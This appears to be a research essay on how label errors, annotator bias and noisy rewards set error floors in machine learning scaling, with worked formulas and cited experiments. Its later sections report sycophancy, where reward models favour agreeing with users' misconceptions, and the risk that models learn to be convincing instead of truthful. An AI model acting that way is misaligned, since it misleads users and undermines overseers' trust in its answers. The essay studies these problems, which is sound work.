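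*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten popular test sets. Later estimates for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, are much higher. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared ImageNet's 50,000 validation labels with two later rounds of human labelling. According to one round, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong, and according to the other, 15.7% are. The two rounds agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images, so the error rate depends on who checks the labels.

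Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples from fifteen benchmarks. They gave the questions to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. If the question or its answer was faulty, they corrected the answer or removed the question. In a sample of 300 maths word problems from the benchmark SVAMP, they removed 27 and corrected 3. This reduced the average number of errors per model from 18.8 to 4.3 for models available in January 2025. On GSM8K, the average fell from 10.1 to 5.2. But on high-school maths questions from another benchmark, MMLU, only 5% of the models' errors came from faulty questions or answers.

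The remaining errors were real mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, correctly calculated that a school trip needed 737 buses, then rounded up to 738 even though 737 was already a whole number. So it can be as wrong to attribute the remaining errors to label noise as to a permanent limit.

Newer models can expose errors in an answer key. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested whether models could identify a word's intended meaning in a sentence, and corrected the labels on 211 test items. With the corrected labels, GPT-5.5 gained 190 correct answers and lost 5. It could not have memorized the new labels, because they did not exist when it was trained.

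Wrong labels can also hide a permanent limit. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that about 10.5% of the labels are wrong in RVL-CDIP, a benchmark for sorting scanned documents into categories. A model that scores 98.8% disagrees with only 1.2% of the labels. If the test set has the same share of wrong labels as the whole collection, the model must reproduce nearly nine-tenths of them, and so misclassify more than 9% of the documents.

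Mistakes in a test's answer key make a model look worse than it is if it had no way to learn them, and better than it is if its training labels contain the same mistakes.

### A plateau in labels that falls with model size

An error can also stop shrinking because only one resource is being increased while another is limiting performance. In the Chinchilla formula, for instance, more data cannot remove the loss that comes from limited model size.

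Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured the effect for labelled examples. A safety probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity and flags content such as false statements or harmful requests. They trained probes on 20 language models from five families, using between 32 and a million labels. They measured error as the probability that a probe wrongly ranks a random pair of examples, one that should be flagged and one that shouldn't, so guessing gives an error of 0.5.

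One of the six tasks was to tell true statements from false ones, in pairs such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps". For each size of the Qwen2.5 model, the error fell as the number of labels increased and then levelled off. Someone who studied only the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, would have seen the error level off at about 0.18, but the 72-billion-parameter model had an error of 0.056 with the same million labels.

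Wu and Wei describe the plateau for a model with $N$ billion parameters as

$$E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22}$$

which falls by about 14% with each doubling of model size. For $D$ labels, they add a term for the distance still to go:

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \bigl(0.5 - E(N)\bigr)\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}, \qquad B = 3{,}400$$

The fraction is 1 with no labels and approaches 0 as labels accumulate. By this formula, unlimited extra labels would improve the smallest model's probe by only about 0.002 over its result at a million labels. Larger models also need fewer labels. Fitting each model separately, Wu and Wei estimated that the smallest needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its plateau, while the largest needed only 240.

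This is strong evidence against reading a plateau in labels as a permanent limit, but it does not show that the error would fall to zero. Although the formula for $E(N)$ has no constant term, its predictions for the next larger model, across tasks and families, were within 0.02 of the measured error in only 72% of cases, so it could easily miss a floor of 0.01 or 0.02. Also, the labels for true and false statements came from a database of facts, not people's judgments. The power law fitted less well when the task was to spot content policy violations, where the labels came partly from human votes. Wu and Wei suggest that noisier labels may be the reason.

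### Questions that stay wrong at every size

Average error can fall smoothly while models never improve on some questions. To find those questions, researchers have to track each one separately, as Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) did in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*. They tested 26 models that answer questions about images, from two families, InternVL and QwenVL. The language part of each model had between 1 and 72 billion parameters. The multiple-choice questions came from four benchmarks of detailed images, resized to between 224 and 4,096 pixels on the longer side. The tests covered 650 combinations of model, benchmark and image size, and produced almost 537,000 usable answers.

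They first fitted a formula like Chinchilla's to the average error, with the number of visual tokens (the pieces of the image that reach the language model) in place of training tokens. The constant in this formula is the fitted floor. They fitted the formula separately to 20 combinations of model series and benchmark, and in 12 of these the floor was 0.1%, the lowest value the procedure allowed. Other estimates were much higher but often very uncertain. For Qwen3-VL on the benchmark TreeBench, the estimate was 40%, with a 95% interval from 0.1% to 52%. Even when the interval was narrow, the estimate could depend on the settings of the fit. For InternVL3.5 on MME-RealWorld, the interval ran from 44% to 48%, but the estimate fell to 38% when the researchers restricted the range of exponents the fit could use.

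Zhao and colleagues then tracked each question through all the model sizes and image sizes of one model series. They call each record a trajectory, and 15,830 of them had enough data for a detailed analysis. Average accuracy was below 20% in 34.1% of these trajectories, whereas guessing on a question with four options would average 25%.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that about a third of the questions are out of reach at every scale they tested, but low average accuracy does not establish this. In 6.6% of the low-accuracy trajectories, accuracy reached at least 50% in the quarter of configurations with the most compute. From the lowest-compute quarter to the highest, the probability of the correct option rose by more than 0.05 in 32.1% of the low-accuracy trajectories and fell by more than 0.05 in 27.8%.

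A stricter rule selects trajectories that are both poor and flat. It requires all of the following:

- The average probability of the correct option is below 0.20 in the quarter with the most compute.
- This probability differs by at most 0.05 from that in the quarter with the least compute.
- It also differs by at most 0.05 from that in the next-highest quarter.
- The fitted trend over all configurations is at most 0.01 per doubling of compute, up or down.

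The rule selects 1,502 trajectories, or 9.5%. With scores adjusted for the number of answer options, so that guessing scores zero, and a threshold of 0.10, it selects 1,296, or 8.2%. The share depends heavily on the cutoffs, ranging from 3.5% to 18.4% across the alternatives that Zhao and colleagues tried. When they split the configurations in half, about two-thirds of the trajectories selected on one half also met the adjusted rule on the other.

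An average can hide such questions. On HR-Bench, the fitted floor was 0.1% for all five model series, yet 3.9% of the trajectories met the adjusted rule.

These trajectories are known to persist only over the tested range. A gain just under 0.01 per doubling would meet the rule's trend condition, but over ten further doublings it could add almost 0.10 to the probability of the correct answer. Larger models in a series may also differ from smaller ones in their training data, training methods and the part that processes images, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of scale. The study did not vary human training signals, so it can't link the stubborn questions to them.

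Zhao and colleagues found that questions requiring reasoning met the adjusted rule more often than questions about perception (11.1% against 6.7%). In separate fits to groups of questions, the skill required accounted for 37% of the variation in fitted floors, and the type of scene accounted for 8%. These patterns help locate the failures, but they don't distinguish hard questions from questions with wrong answer keys, because models of every size would be marked wrong on both.

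Other benchmarks suggest how much that ambiguity can matter. Guo found that 66 image classifiers all missed the same 1,892 ImageNet images. Among those whose labels the later annotators could settle, 61% had a wrong label, against 11.1% in the whole set. Only 11% had a correct label and showed a single object. In *FinExam-10K* (2026), a set of finance exam questions, all 17 models missed 188 questions, and 75% of these were missing context that a larger model would also lack. *From Small to Large* (2026) published three of the 107 medical questions that all twelve of its models missed. On each, the models all gave the same answer, which differed from the answer key, and one of the questions referred to a figure that the dataset did not include.

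We can't assume that any of these rates applies to Zhao and colleagues' questions. For example, ImageNet-A's creators had people select clear images after a model had failed on them. Guo estimated that 10% of the labels in ImageNet-A were wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole.

### What a test of the claim needs

An experiment to detect an error floor caused by human supervision needs a wide range of scale and a target known independently of the human signal. It also needs models that differ only in their training signal, because a plateau in a single curve could come from the task, the model or the test.

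Han, Saria and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Scaling Laws*, used a design of this kind. They trained similar models on original and altered versions of the same text, images and speech. Reversible alterations, which keep all the information, left the scaling curves almost unchanged. Irreversible ones, such as merging several tokens into one, made the curves level off. Han and colleagues model the level as

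$$E + \kappa(1-\rho)^{\mu}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the information about the target that survives, and $\kappa$ and $\mu$ are fitted constants. If everything survives, $\rho$ is 1 and the extra term disappears. But the alterations were artificial and did not imitate human mistakes. In the text experiments, merging tokens also made the next token easier to predict, which lowered the loss, so a fair comparison needs a target that stays the same throughout.

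For the grading job, the company could choose answers it can check without graders, for example by running the code. It would train one set of models of many sizes on the human grades, and a second set of the same sizes on the correct verdicts for the same answers. It would then measure how accurately both sets judge new answers. If the gap in accuracy shrinks towards zero as scale grows, scaling is removing the error that came from the graders. If the gap stays at several points over a thousandfold range of scale, that is good evidence of a limit within that range, though it can't prove that the limit is permanent. To find out whether the number of grading mistakes or their pattern causes the gap, the company could train a third set on the correct verdicts after flipping some at random, in the same proportion that the graders got wrong.

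## Random labelling mistakes and why more data removes them

Suppose graders press the wrong button 40% of the time, whatever answer they are grading. A single grade then gives almost no information about the correct verdict, only $1 - h(0.4) \approx 0.03$ bits. But if 101 such graders grade the same answer independently, the majority is wrong only about 2% of the time. With 1,001 graders, it is wrong less than once in a billion times.

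More data removes random labelling mistakes because the lead of right grades over wrong ones grows in proportion to the number of grades, while random fluctuations in that lead grow only with the square root of that number. With 101 grades, the expected lead is about 20 and a typical fluctuation is about 10. With 1,001 grades, the lead is about 200 and the fluctuation about 31. The information-theoretic floor theorem leaves out this averaging.

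### Learning from one label per item

Companies rarely pay for 101 grades of the same answer, but a learner can average grades across answers. If thousands of answers contain the same arithmetic mistake, about 60% of their grades will be "wrong". A learner that recognizes the mistake can infer from that majority that all of these answers are wrong.

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, proved that this works. Their learner has a list of $N$ possible rules, one of which is correct, and chance flips each label independently with probability $p$, which is below one half. A rule that is wrong on a share $d$ of items disagrees with a label in two cases: the rule is wrong and the label is right, or the rule is right and the label is wrong. Its rate of disagreement is therefore

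$$d(1-p) + (1-d)p = p + d(1-2p)$$

The correct rule has the lowest rate. With $p = 0.4$, it disagrees with 40% of the labels, while a rule that is wrong on 5% of items disagrees with 41%. The learner needs enough labels to detect that difference, and then picks the rule with the fewest disagreements. To get an error of at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, this many labels are enough:

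$$m = \frac{2}{\epsilon^2(1-2p)^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

To choose among 1,000 possible rules with an error of at most 5% and 99% confidence, a learner needs at most about 15,000 labels if 10% of them are wrong and 244,000 if 40% are wrong. It may need far fewer.

The factor $(1-2p)^2$ has a simple explanation. Write "right" as +1 and "wrong" as −1. The average label is then $1-2p$ times the true value, so at $p = 0.4$ the signal is a fifth of its full strength. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so making up for a signal five times weaker takes 25 times as many. In other words, $D$ noisy labels are worth about

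$$D_{\text{eff}} = D(1-2p)^2$$

correct ones. This is the *effective sample size*.

| Share of labels flipped | Value of 100,000 labels, in correct labels | Labels needed to match one correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64,000 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 36,000 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 16,000 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 4,000 | 25 |
| 49% | 40 | 2,500 |

Random mistakes can therefore greatly increase the amount of data a learner needs, but enough data can still bring its error close to zero as long as $p$ stays below one half and the learner can represent the correct rule.

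### Why the loss stays high when the verdicts are right

With 40% of labels flipped, the model that fits them best gives the correct verdict a probability of 60%, however much data it has. Its average loss is 0.673, only 3% lower than the 0.693 of a model that guesses by giving every verdict 50%. The remaining loss is irreducible, but the model can still get every verdict right by always picking the more probable one.

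However, picking the more probable label can fail when one kind of mistake is more common than the other. Suppose graders mark 60% of right answers as wrong, but only 10% of wrong answers as right. Right and wrong answers then both get mostly "wrong" grades, so a model that predicts the most likely grade rejects everything. But right answers still get a "right" grade 40% of the time, compared with 10% for wrong answers. A model that accepts an answer when the predicted chance of a "right" grade is above 25% therefore makes no mistakes.

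Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues proved in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013) that a correction of this kind works whenever the two error rates total less than 100%. With suitable weights on the two kinds of mistake, the error on noisy labels equals a positive multiple of the true error plus a constant, so minimizing one minimizes the other. The developer can estimate the weights from the noisy data. On an artificial dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted, their methods were over 88% accurate.

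### Training on labels that are mostly wrong

The theory assumes that the learner picks a rule from a fixed list. Neural networks learn differently, and they might have learned the errors too. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For every correctly labelled image, they added up to 100 with random labels. At 100, about 11% of all the labels were correct, since a random label is right one time in ten. Their best network still identified 91% of new digits, while the simplest identified only about 40%.

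The amount of data needed grew roughly as the effective sample size would suggest. With 10 random labels for each correct one, the network needed 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy, or 22,000 labels in all. With 50 random labels for each correct one, it needed 10,000 correct labels, or 510,000 in all. The share of informative labels fell by a factor of 4.6, and the total number of labels needed rose by a factor of 23, close to the square of 4.6.

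Language models now write many training labels. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) measured how much errors in such labels matter. They trained a model with 395 million parameters to choose among options, such as which department should handle a message, using 2,818 examples written and labelled by another model. With the original labels, accuracy was 86.9%. Replacing 10% of the labels at random had no detectable effect, but replacing 20% lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, and replacing 40% lowered it by 8.7 points.

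With half of the examples, the same 20% noise lowered the score by 5.6 points, so the loss shrank as the data grew. Khan and Misri estimate that training on the full set with 20% noise worked as well as training on 39% as many clean examples. The formula gives 36%, but it assumes two possible labels and many of these questions had more, so the close match may be partly luck. Each noisy result also comes from a single training run.

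For pretraining, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added a measure of data quality to the Chinchilla formula:

$$L(N,D,Q) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}Q^{\gamma}}$$

$Q$ is the share of text samples left intact. In the other samples, the researchers replaced half of the tokens. They estimated $\gamma$ at about 0.40 for next-token prediction and 0.17 for translation. Because theory suggests an exponent of at least 1, they concluded that models tolerate corruption better than theory predicts. But the theoretical exponent applies to the effective amount of data, which in this formula is $D\,Q^{\gamma/\beta}$, so it should be compared with $\gamma/\beta$. Using the fitted values of $\beta$, that ratio is about 1.0 for next-token prediction and 0.7 for translation. A dataset with half of its samples corrupted is therefore equivalent to a clean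 dataset about 50% of its size for next-token prediction and 62% for translation. Discarding the corrupted samples would also leave 50%.

In this formula, poor data quality affects only the term that shrinks with more data. The formula fitted the next-token results over a hundredfold range of dataset sizes, though with a single small model. The noise also consisted of random tokens, which are much easier to recognize than a plausible false sentence.

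### Models that beat the players they learned from

If averaging works, a model that imitates many people should be able to outperform each of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transcendence* by training 50-million-parameter language models on written records of chess games, without showing them the board or the rules. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500.

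The outcome depends on *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses its moves. At temperature 1, the model plays each move with the probability it has learned, so it blunders about as often as the players did. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model that perfectly reproduces these probabilities cannot do better than the best player it learned from, provided that every player is equally likely to have supplied any given example. Near temperature 0, the model almost always plays the move with the highest learned probability, which amounts to a majority vote among the players.

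At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of about 1500. For the first model, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that voting mainly removes occasional blunders.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players' mistakes were less varied, and in common positions their moves did vary less. A majority vote can't remove a mistake that most of the players make. But a small model that plays without seeing a board may also struggle to get far beyond 1500, whatever data it is trained on, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

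In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues controlled the mistakes directly by inventing a world of fictional people and places. They simulated experts who each knew a random share of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. Experts who are wrong 80% of the time can still be useful here because their false answers are scattered over many alternatives, so the true answer appears more often than any single false one.

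### Finding the reliable annotators

A simple majority vote gives a careless annotator as much weight as a careful one. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating each annotator's reliability without knowing any correct answers. It starts by treating the majority label for each item as the provisional answer. It then estimates how often each annotator gives each label for each provisional answer. Next, it uses these rates to calculate new probabilities for the answers, giving more weight to the more reliable annotators. The last two steps repeat until the estimates settle.

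Agreement can reveal reliability because accurate annotators agree more often. In a simplified version, each grader $i$ has the same accuracy $a_i$ on right and wrong answers. If errors are independent, the rate at which graders $i$ and $j$ agree satisfies

$$2\,\text{agreement}_{ij} - 1 = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1)$$

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 74% of answers, Ana and Carl on 58%, and Ben and Carl on 56%. The three left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the two that involve Ana and dividing by the third gives $(2a_{\text{Ana}} - 1)^2 = 0.64$. If the graders are better than chance, Ana's accuracy is 90%, and the same calculation gives 80% for Ben and 60% for Carl. With these accuracies, it is best to follow Ana even when Ben and Carl both disagree with her.

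The calculation works only if the graders' errors are independent. Suppose Ben and Carl are both 80% accurate but learned from the same faulty guide and always give the same verdict, while Ana agrees with each of them 74% of the time. The method then rates Ben and Carl as perfect and Ana, who is the best of the three, as 74% accurate. Having the same people grade more answers would only make these wrong estimates more precise.

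### Where averaging stops working

A low average error rate doesn't guarantee that the majority is right on every item. If graders are wrong 60% of the time on one answer in six and never wrong on the rest, the overall error rate is 10%. But on those answers, a majority of 101 grades is wrong about 98% of the time, and adding graders raises that figure. In the experiments by Rolnick and colleagues, when errors were concentrated on particular wrong labels, networks performed well only while the correct label stayed at least slightly more common than any other.

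Errors that favor one plausible alternative do more harm than random errors even before they reach that point. When Khan and Misri changed 20% of the labels to the option that models most often confused with the correct one, accuracy fell by 7.4 points, more than twice the drop from random changes. The full training set was then only as useful as a clean set 16% of its size. Real errors may also favor the confusable option. A second language model disagreed with the test labels on 33 questions with named options, and it chose the confusable option on 16 of them, compared with about 9 expected by chance.

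Averaging also fails if the learner memorizes individual labels. For example, if 40% of grades are flipped, a program that copies the grade of the most similar answer in its training data will be wrong about 40% of the time, even with unlimited data. With enough data, a program that takes a majority vote among the 101 most similar answers would be wrong about 2% of the time. Large neural networks can memorize arbitrary labels, so adding parameters without adding data can make this problem worse.

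Annotators who do worse than chance reverse what the model learns. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed this for reinforcement learning with a checker that makes mistakes. The result depends on

$$J = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{correct}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{incorrect})$$

If $J$ is positive, errors in checking slow learning, but the model still approaches full accuracy, provided it sometimes finds a correct solution at the start. If $J$ is zero, the model learns nothing, and if $J$ is negative, it learns to produce wrong solutions. Rad and colleagues used artificially noisy rewards to train a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code, and its accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when $J$ was negative.

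Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that wrong reference answers do more harm than earlier studies had suggested. Those studies had reported that models improved almost as much when every reference answer was wrong as with correct ones, but at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were in fact correct. When Zhu and Kang removed these, training on the remaining wrong answers gave 8–10% lower accuracy on maths tests than training on correct ones. With half of the answers wrong, none of the five algorithms they tried closed the gap.

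The two results are compatible because they involve different kinds of error. Rad and colleagues' theory assumes that mistakes in the reward are independent of each other. But a wrong entry in an answer key rejects every correct solution to that problem and accepts any solution with the matching mistake. For that problem, $J$ is negative whenever the model sometimes makes the mistake, however accurate the rest of the key is. Zhu and Kang also took their wrong answers from the model they were training, so the model already tended to produce them.

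Zhu and Kang found a similar loss of accuracy with real human errors. They had to correct 372 of 600 questions sampled from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. Five models trained on the original versions were 5.7–12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. The experiment measured this loss at only one dataset size, and a larger dataset might reduce it if different questions had unrelated errors.

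## Mistakes that people share

In the version of the grading job with trick questions, such as how many months have 28 days, every grader gets the same tenth of the answers wrong. A majority vote of 1,001 graders therefore makes the same mistakes as a single grader.

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, give a formula for how much extra annotators help. Suppose annotators estimate a number, such as the percentage of women who would find an online comment toxic. Their estimates have an average error, or bias, of $\mu$ and vary around that average with variance $V$. The deviations of any two annotators have a correlation of $\rho$. The average of $k$ estimates then has a mean squared error of

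$$\text{MSE}(k) = \mu^2 + \rho V + \frac{(1-\rho)V}{k}$$

Adding annotators reduces only the part of their error that is independent between annotators. Suppose annotators share a bias of 10 percentage points, individual judgments typically vary around that bias by 20 points, and those variations have a correlation of 0.1 between annotators. One annotator is then typically off by 22 points, an average of ten by 13, and an average of a hundred by 12. Even the average of unlimited annotators would typically be off by 11.8 points.

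The two remaining terms have different causes. The bias appears in every crowd that developers recruit and question in the same way. The correlated deviations are specific to one crowd, whose members may have read the same news or come from the same website. Averaging across several unrelated crowds therefore reduces the correlated deviations but not the bias.

A model trained on such labels has the same limit, because a better learner only gets closer to the average label, bias included.

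Scaling can even increase the error on the target. In the grading job, a small model that can't recognize trick questions might judge half of them correctly by luck and make mistakes on 4% of the other answers, for a total error of 8.6%. A larger model that learns every pattern in the grades judges all the ordinary answers correctly and all the trick questions incorrectly, so its error is 10%, even though its agreement with the grades has risen from 91.4% to 100%.

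### When models judge opinions better than people

Amin and colleagues used their formula to compare how well people and language models guess a group's reactions. Each of 120 online comments had been rated by at least 50 members of the group, which gave a reliable percentage who found it toxic. Other people and several models then guessed that percentage.

A single guess from a model was more accurate than a single guess from a person for all three gender groups. Human guesses varied more, and people consistently underestimated how many group members would find a comment toxic. For women's reactions, one guess from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers. With enough answers, the women's average becomes more accurate than the model's guess, because women's answers about their own reactions are an unbiased measure of women's reactions, while the model's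 bias remains.

Most of the models' remaining error was bias, so asking the same model repeatedly helped little. Mixing models from different families gave modest gains, but the mixture was often worse than the best single model. In matched pairs of models, post-training cut variance about tenfold and generally increased bias.

The models' advantage also depended on the group. On a second dataset, a model's error grew as the group became more specific or less common. People outperformed most models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Larger models generally did better, though some mid-sized models beat larger ones from other families. Step-by-step reasoning could make the predictions worse, because models started applying their own definition of toxicity instead of estimating what people would say.

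### Why a learner can't simply subtract the bias

If the bias were known, a learner could subtract it. But finding the bias requires telling people's mistakes apart from what they really want or believe.

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He argues that even in this most favourable case, nobody knows how to work out in general what the person wants. A more accurate model of the person only gets closer to imitating them. To do better than the person, the learner needs a theory of which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, and predictive accuracy does not provide one.

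*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) formalises this difficulty as a theorem. It models a person as a reward function $R$, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$, and has to infer both $R$ and $p$ from it.

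Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. Suppose someone orders cake every day. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

- They want cake and choose what they want.
- They want to avoid cake and always choose what they want least.
- They want nothing in particular and order cake out of habit.

When many explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong show that this doesn't help when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Given the true explanation, a short program can compute the person's behaviour, and a few more instructions can turn that behaviour into "this person values exactly what they do", so this false explanation is at most slightly longer than the true one. Reversing the sign of both the values and the planner also leaves the behaviour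 unchanged and adds very little length, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

The proof assumes a programming language that can express these operations briefly. Mindermann and Armstrong also argue, without proving it, that the true explanation is much longer than the false ones. It has to specify how strong each human bias is and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If they are right, a preference for simplicity leads the learner away from the true explanation.

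The same ambiguity affects labels. The grades are equally consistent with graders who are right about everything and graders who fall for trick questions, as in the causal version of the floor theorem.

In a related argument about scale, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute writes in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that raters' errors are "regular, compactly describable, predictable", so the best predictor of their ratings has to predict the errors too. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a model may learn to be convincing instead of truthful if supervisors regularly reward answers because of their own false beliefs.

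Yudkowsky's argument holds for a model rewarded only for matching the ratings. But regular errors are the easiest to correct once someone notices them, because a single rule can fix thousands of labels. Yudkowsky also argues that mistaken beliefs have a natural check that mistaken goals lack, since a false belief eventually leads to wrong predictions. A model that has read many calendars has evidence against the graders' verdict on months, but it may have none against a mistaken idea of what people value.

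### Weak feedback and misleading feedback

Raters may be reliable on most cases and unreliable on a few. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, calculates how many comparisons a learner needs when the trouble is confined to a share $\alpha$ of cases. There are two possible worlds, which disagree about the better response in those cases. If acting on the wrong world costs $G$, then after $n$ comparisons the expected loss in the worse of the two worlds is at least

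$$\frac{G}{4}\,e^{-4n\alpha\varepsilon\,\operatorname{artanh}(2\varepsilon)}$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how far the raters' choices depart from a coin toss. Suppose that 1% of cases are hard and that raters split 60 to 40 on them, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. Reducing the loss to 1% of $G$ takes at least 4,000 comparisons. If only 0.1% of cases are hard, it takes at least 40,000. A reliable way of flagging the hard cases would help enormously. About 230 comparisons on flagged cases would be enough, though a developer would have to search through some 23,000 cases to find them.

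This bound falls to zero as comparisons accumulate, so it describes how much data is needed to reduce the error, not a minimum error that always remains. But it doesn't match the feedback that Gaikwad defines. In the first world, raters choose the better response 60% of the time, and in the second, 40% of the time. Suppose response A is better in the first world and response B is better in the second. Raters then choose A 60% of the time in both worlds, because in the second they choose B only 40% of the time. The labels have the same distribution in both worlds, so collecting more of them can't help determine which world is real, even if every hard case is flagged.

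The formula is correct if raters favour the better response 60% of the time in both worlds, so it applies to feedback that is weak but right more often than not. If nobody knows whether the majority of raters is right in the hard cases, the loss in the worse world is at least half of $G$.

### Assumptions about which errors are likely

These results show that goals cannot be separated from errors without assumptions about people. In practice, researchers always make some. The Bradley-Terry formula, for example, implies that raters make random mistakes, and fewer when one response is much better. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that consistent mistakes mislead a learner that assumes this "noisy rationality", because it treats a repeated mistake as something people want.

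A more realistic model of error can do better. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) model a person as planning for a while, acting, and then planning again. If the person walks into a dead end, the learner can infer that they planned poorly rather than that they wanted to be there. Other researchers have inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards.

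Christiano accepts that simple models of human error work in narrow domains. They might be good enough for driving from one place to another, but he doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company, where the consequences spread much further and nobody has a good list of the mistakes people make.

Mindermann and Armstrong propose normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these, because they often agree about when someone is being irrational. A language model might learn many such judgments from text in which people discuss each other's mistakes. The theorem still applies, since writing is also behaviour, but the extra assumption is modest. It is that people are usually right when they think carefully and call something a mistake.

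Another way to make up for the missing information is to check some of the labels. In the grading job, experts could check 200 randomly chosen answers, about 20 of which would be to trick questions. That might be enough to reveal the pattern and correct all 10,000 wrong grades. A small amount of better information can make a large, biased dataset useful in a way that more grades from the same graders would not.

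### Popular falsehoods and larger models

The best-known measurements of a shared error come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. When Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans introduced the test in 2021, larger models generally did worse. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) notes that GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was 17% less truthful than GPT-Neo, with 125 million. One question asks what happens if you smash a mirror, and a larger model was better at learning that people associate broken mirrors with seven years of bad luck. A 2023 study by Ian McKenzie and colleagues found this pattern, called *inverse scaling*, on other tasks and in several model families.

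The trend did not continue. Chinchilla and the larger Gopher had the same kind of training signal, so Chinchilla scored higher on this test because it used scale better.

For GPT-4, the training signal mattered more than scale. OpenAI reported in its 2023 technical report that the pretrained model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, and that the large improvement came after RLHF.

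More recent evidence suggests that frontier models have passed the stage where inverse scaling occurs. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) describes a critical scale for pretrained models. Below it, models that reason better tend to be less truthful, and above it, the two abilities improve together. The paper places all current frontier models above that scale. This is a correlation across models that can also differ in data and training methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of size.

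TruthfulQA also tests a mild kind of shared error, misconceptions that somebody has already corrected. Its answer key depends on those corrections, and similar ones appear in training text. A small model may not know the popular answer, a larger one may learn it, and a still larger one may also learn the correction. Developers can then train the model to give the corrected answer. This would not help with a mistake that nobody has noticed, and no test written by people would include one.

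The questions and answers have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen them in training. A high score today is weaker evidence of general truthfulness than it was then.

### Models that agree with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, for example by accepting a wrong answer the user suggested. If raters like agreement, a model can learn sycophancy directly from preference data.

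Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analyzed a public dataset of human preferences and found that agreement with the user's stated beliefs was among the best predictors of which response people chose. They also tested the model that had scored responses during the training of Claude 2. When a user held a misconception, this model scored a sycophantic response above a brief correction 95% of the time. A correction with a good explanation usually scored above the sycophantic response, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response scored higher almost half the time.

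Even a slight preference among raters can affect how a model behaves. If raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal responses 55% of the time, a Bradley-Terry reward model learns to score that response 0.2 points higher. More comparisons make the estimate of this difference more precise, and reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards agreement whenever those 0.2 points decide which response scores higher.

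Preference data explains only part of sycophancy, because models can also learn it in pretraining. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) gave models a short biography of a user and asked for an opinion. Larger models were more likely to give an opinion that matched the biography. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, did so more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and about language research. The rate was similar with and without RLHF, so these models had become sycophantic in pretraining and feedback had failed to remove it. This makes sense for a system that predicts text, since what people write tends to match the views they have just expressed.

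Another explanation, from Cao, is that once a model has learned everything useful that raters can convey, further training fits the quirks of their feedback, including their preference for agreement. This might explain why feedback makes sycophancy worse in some models, but it can't explain why sycophancy was present before feedback began.

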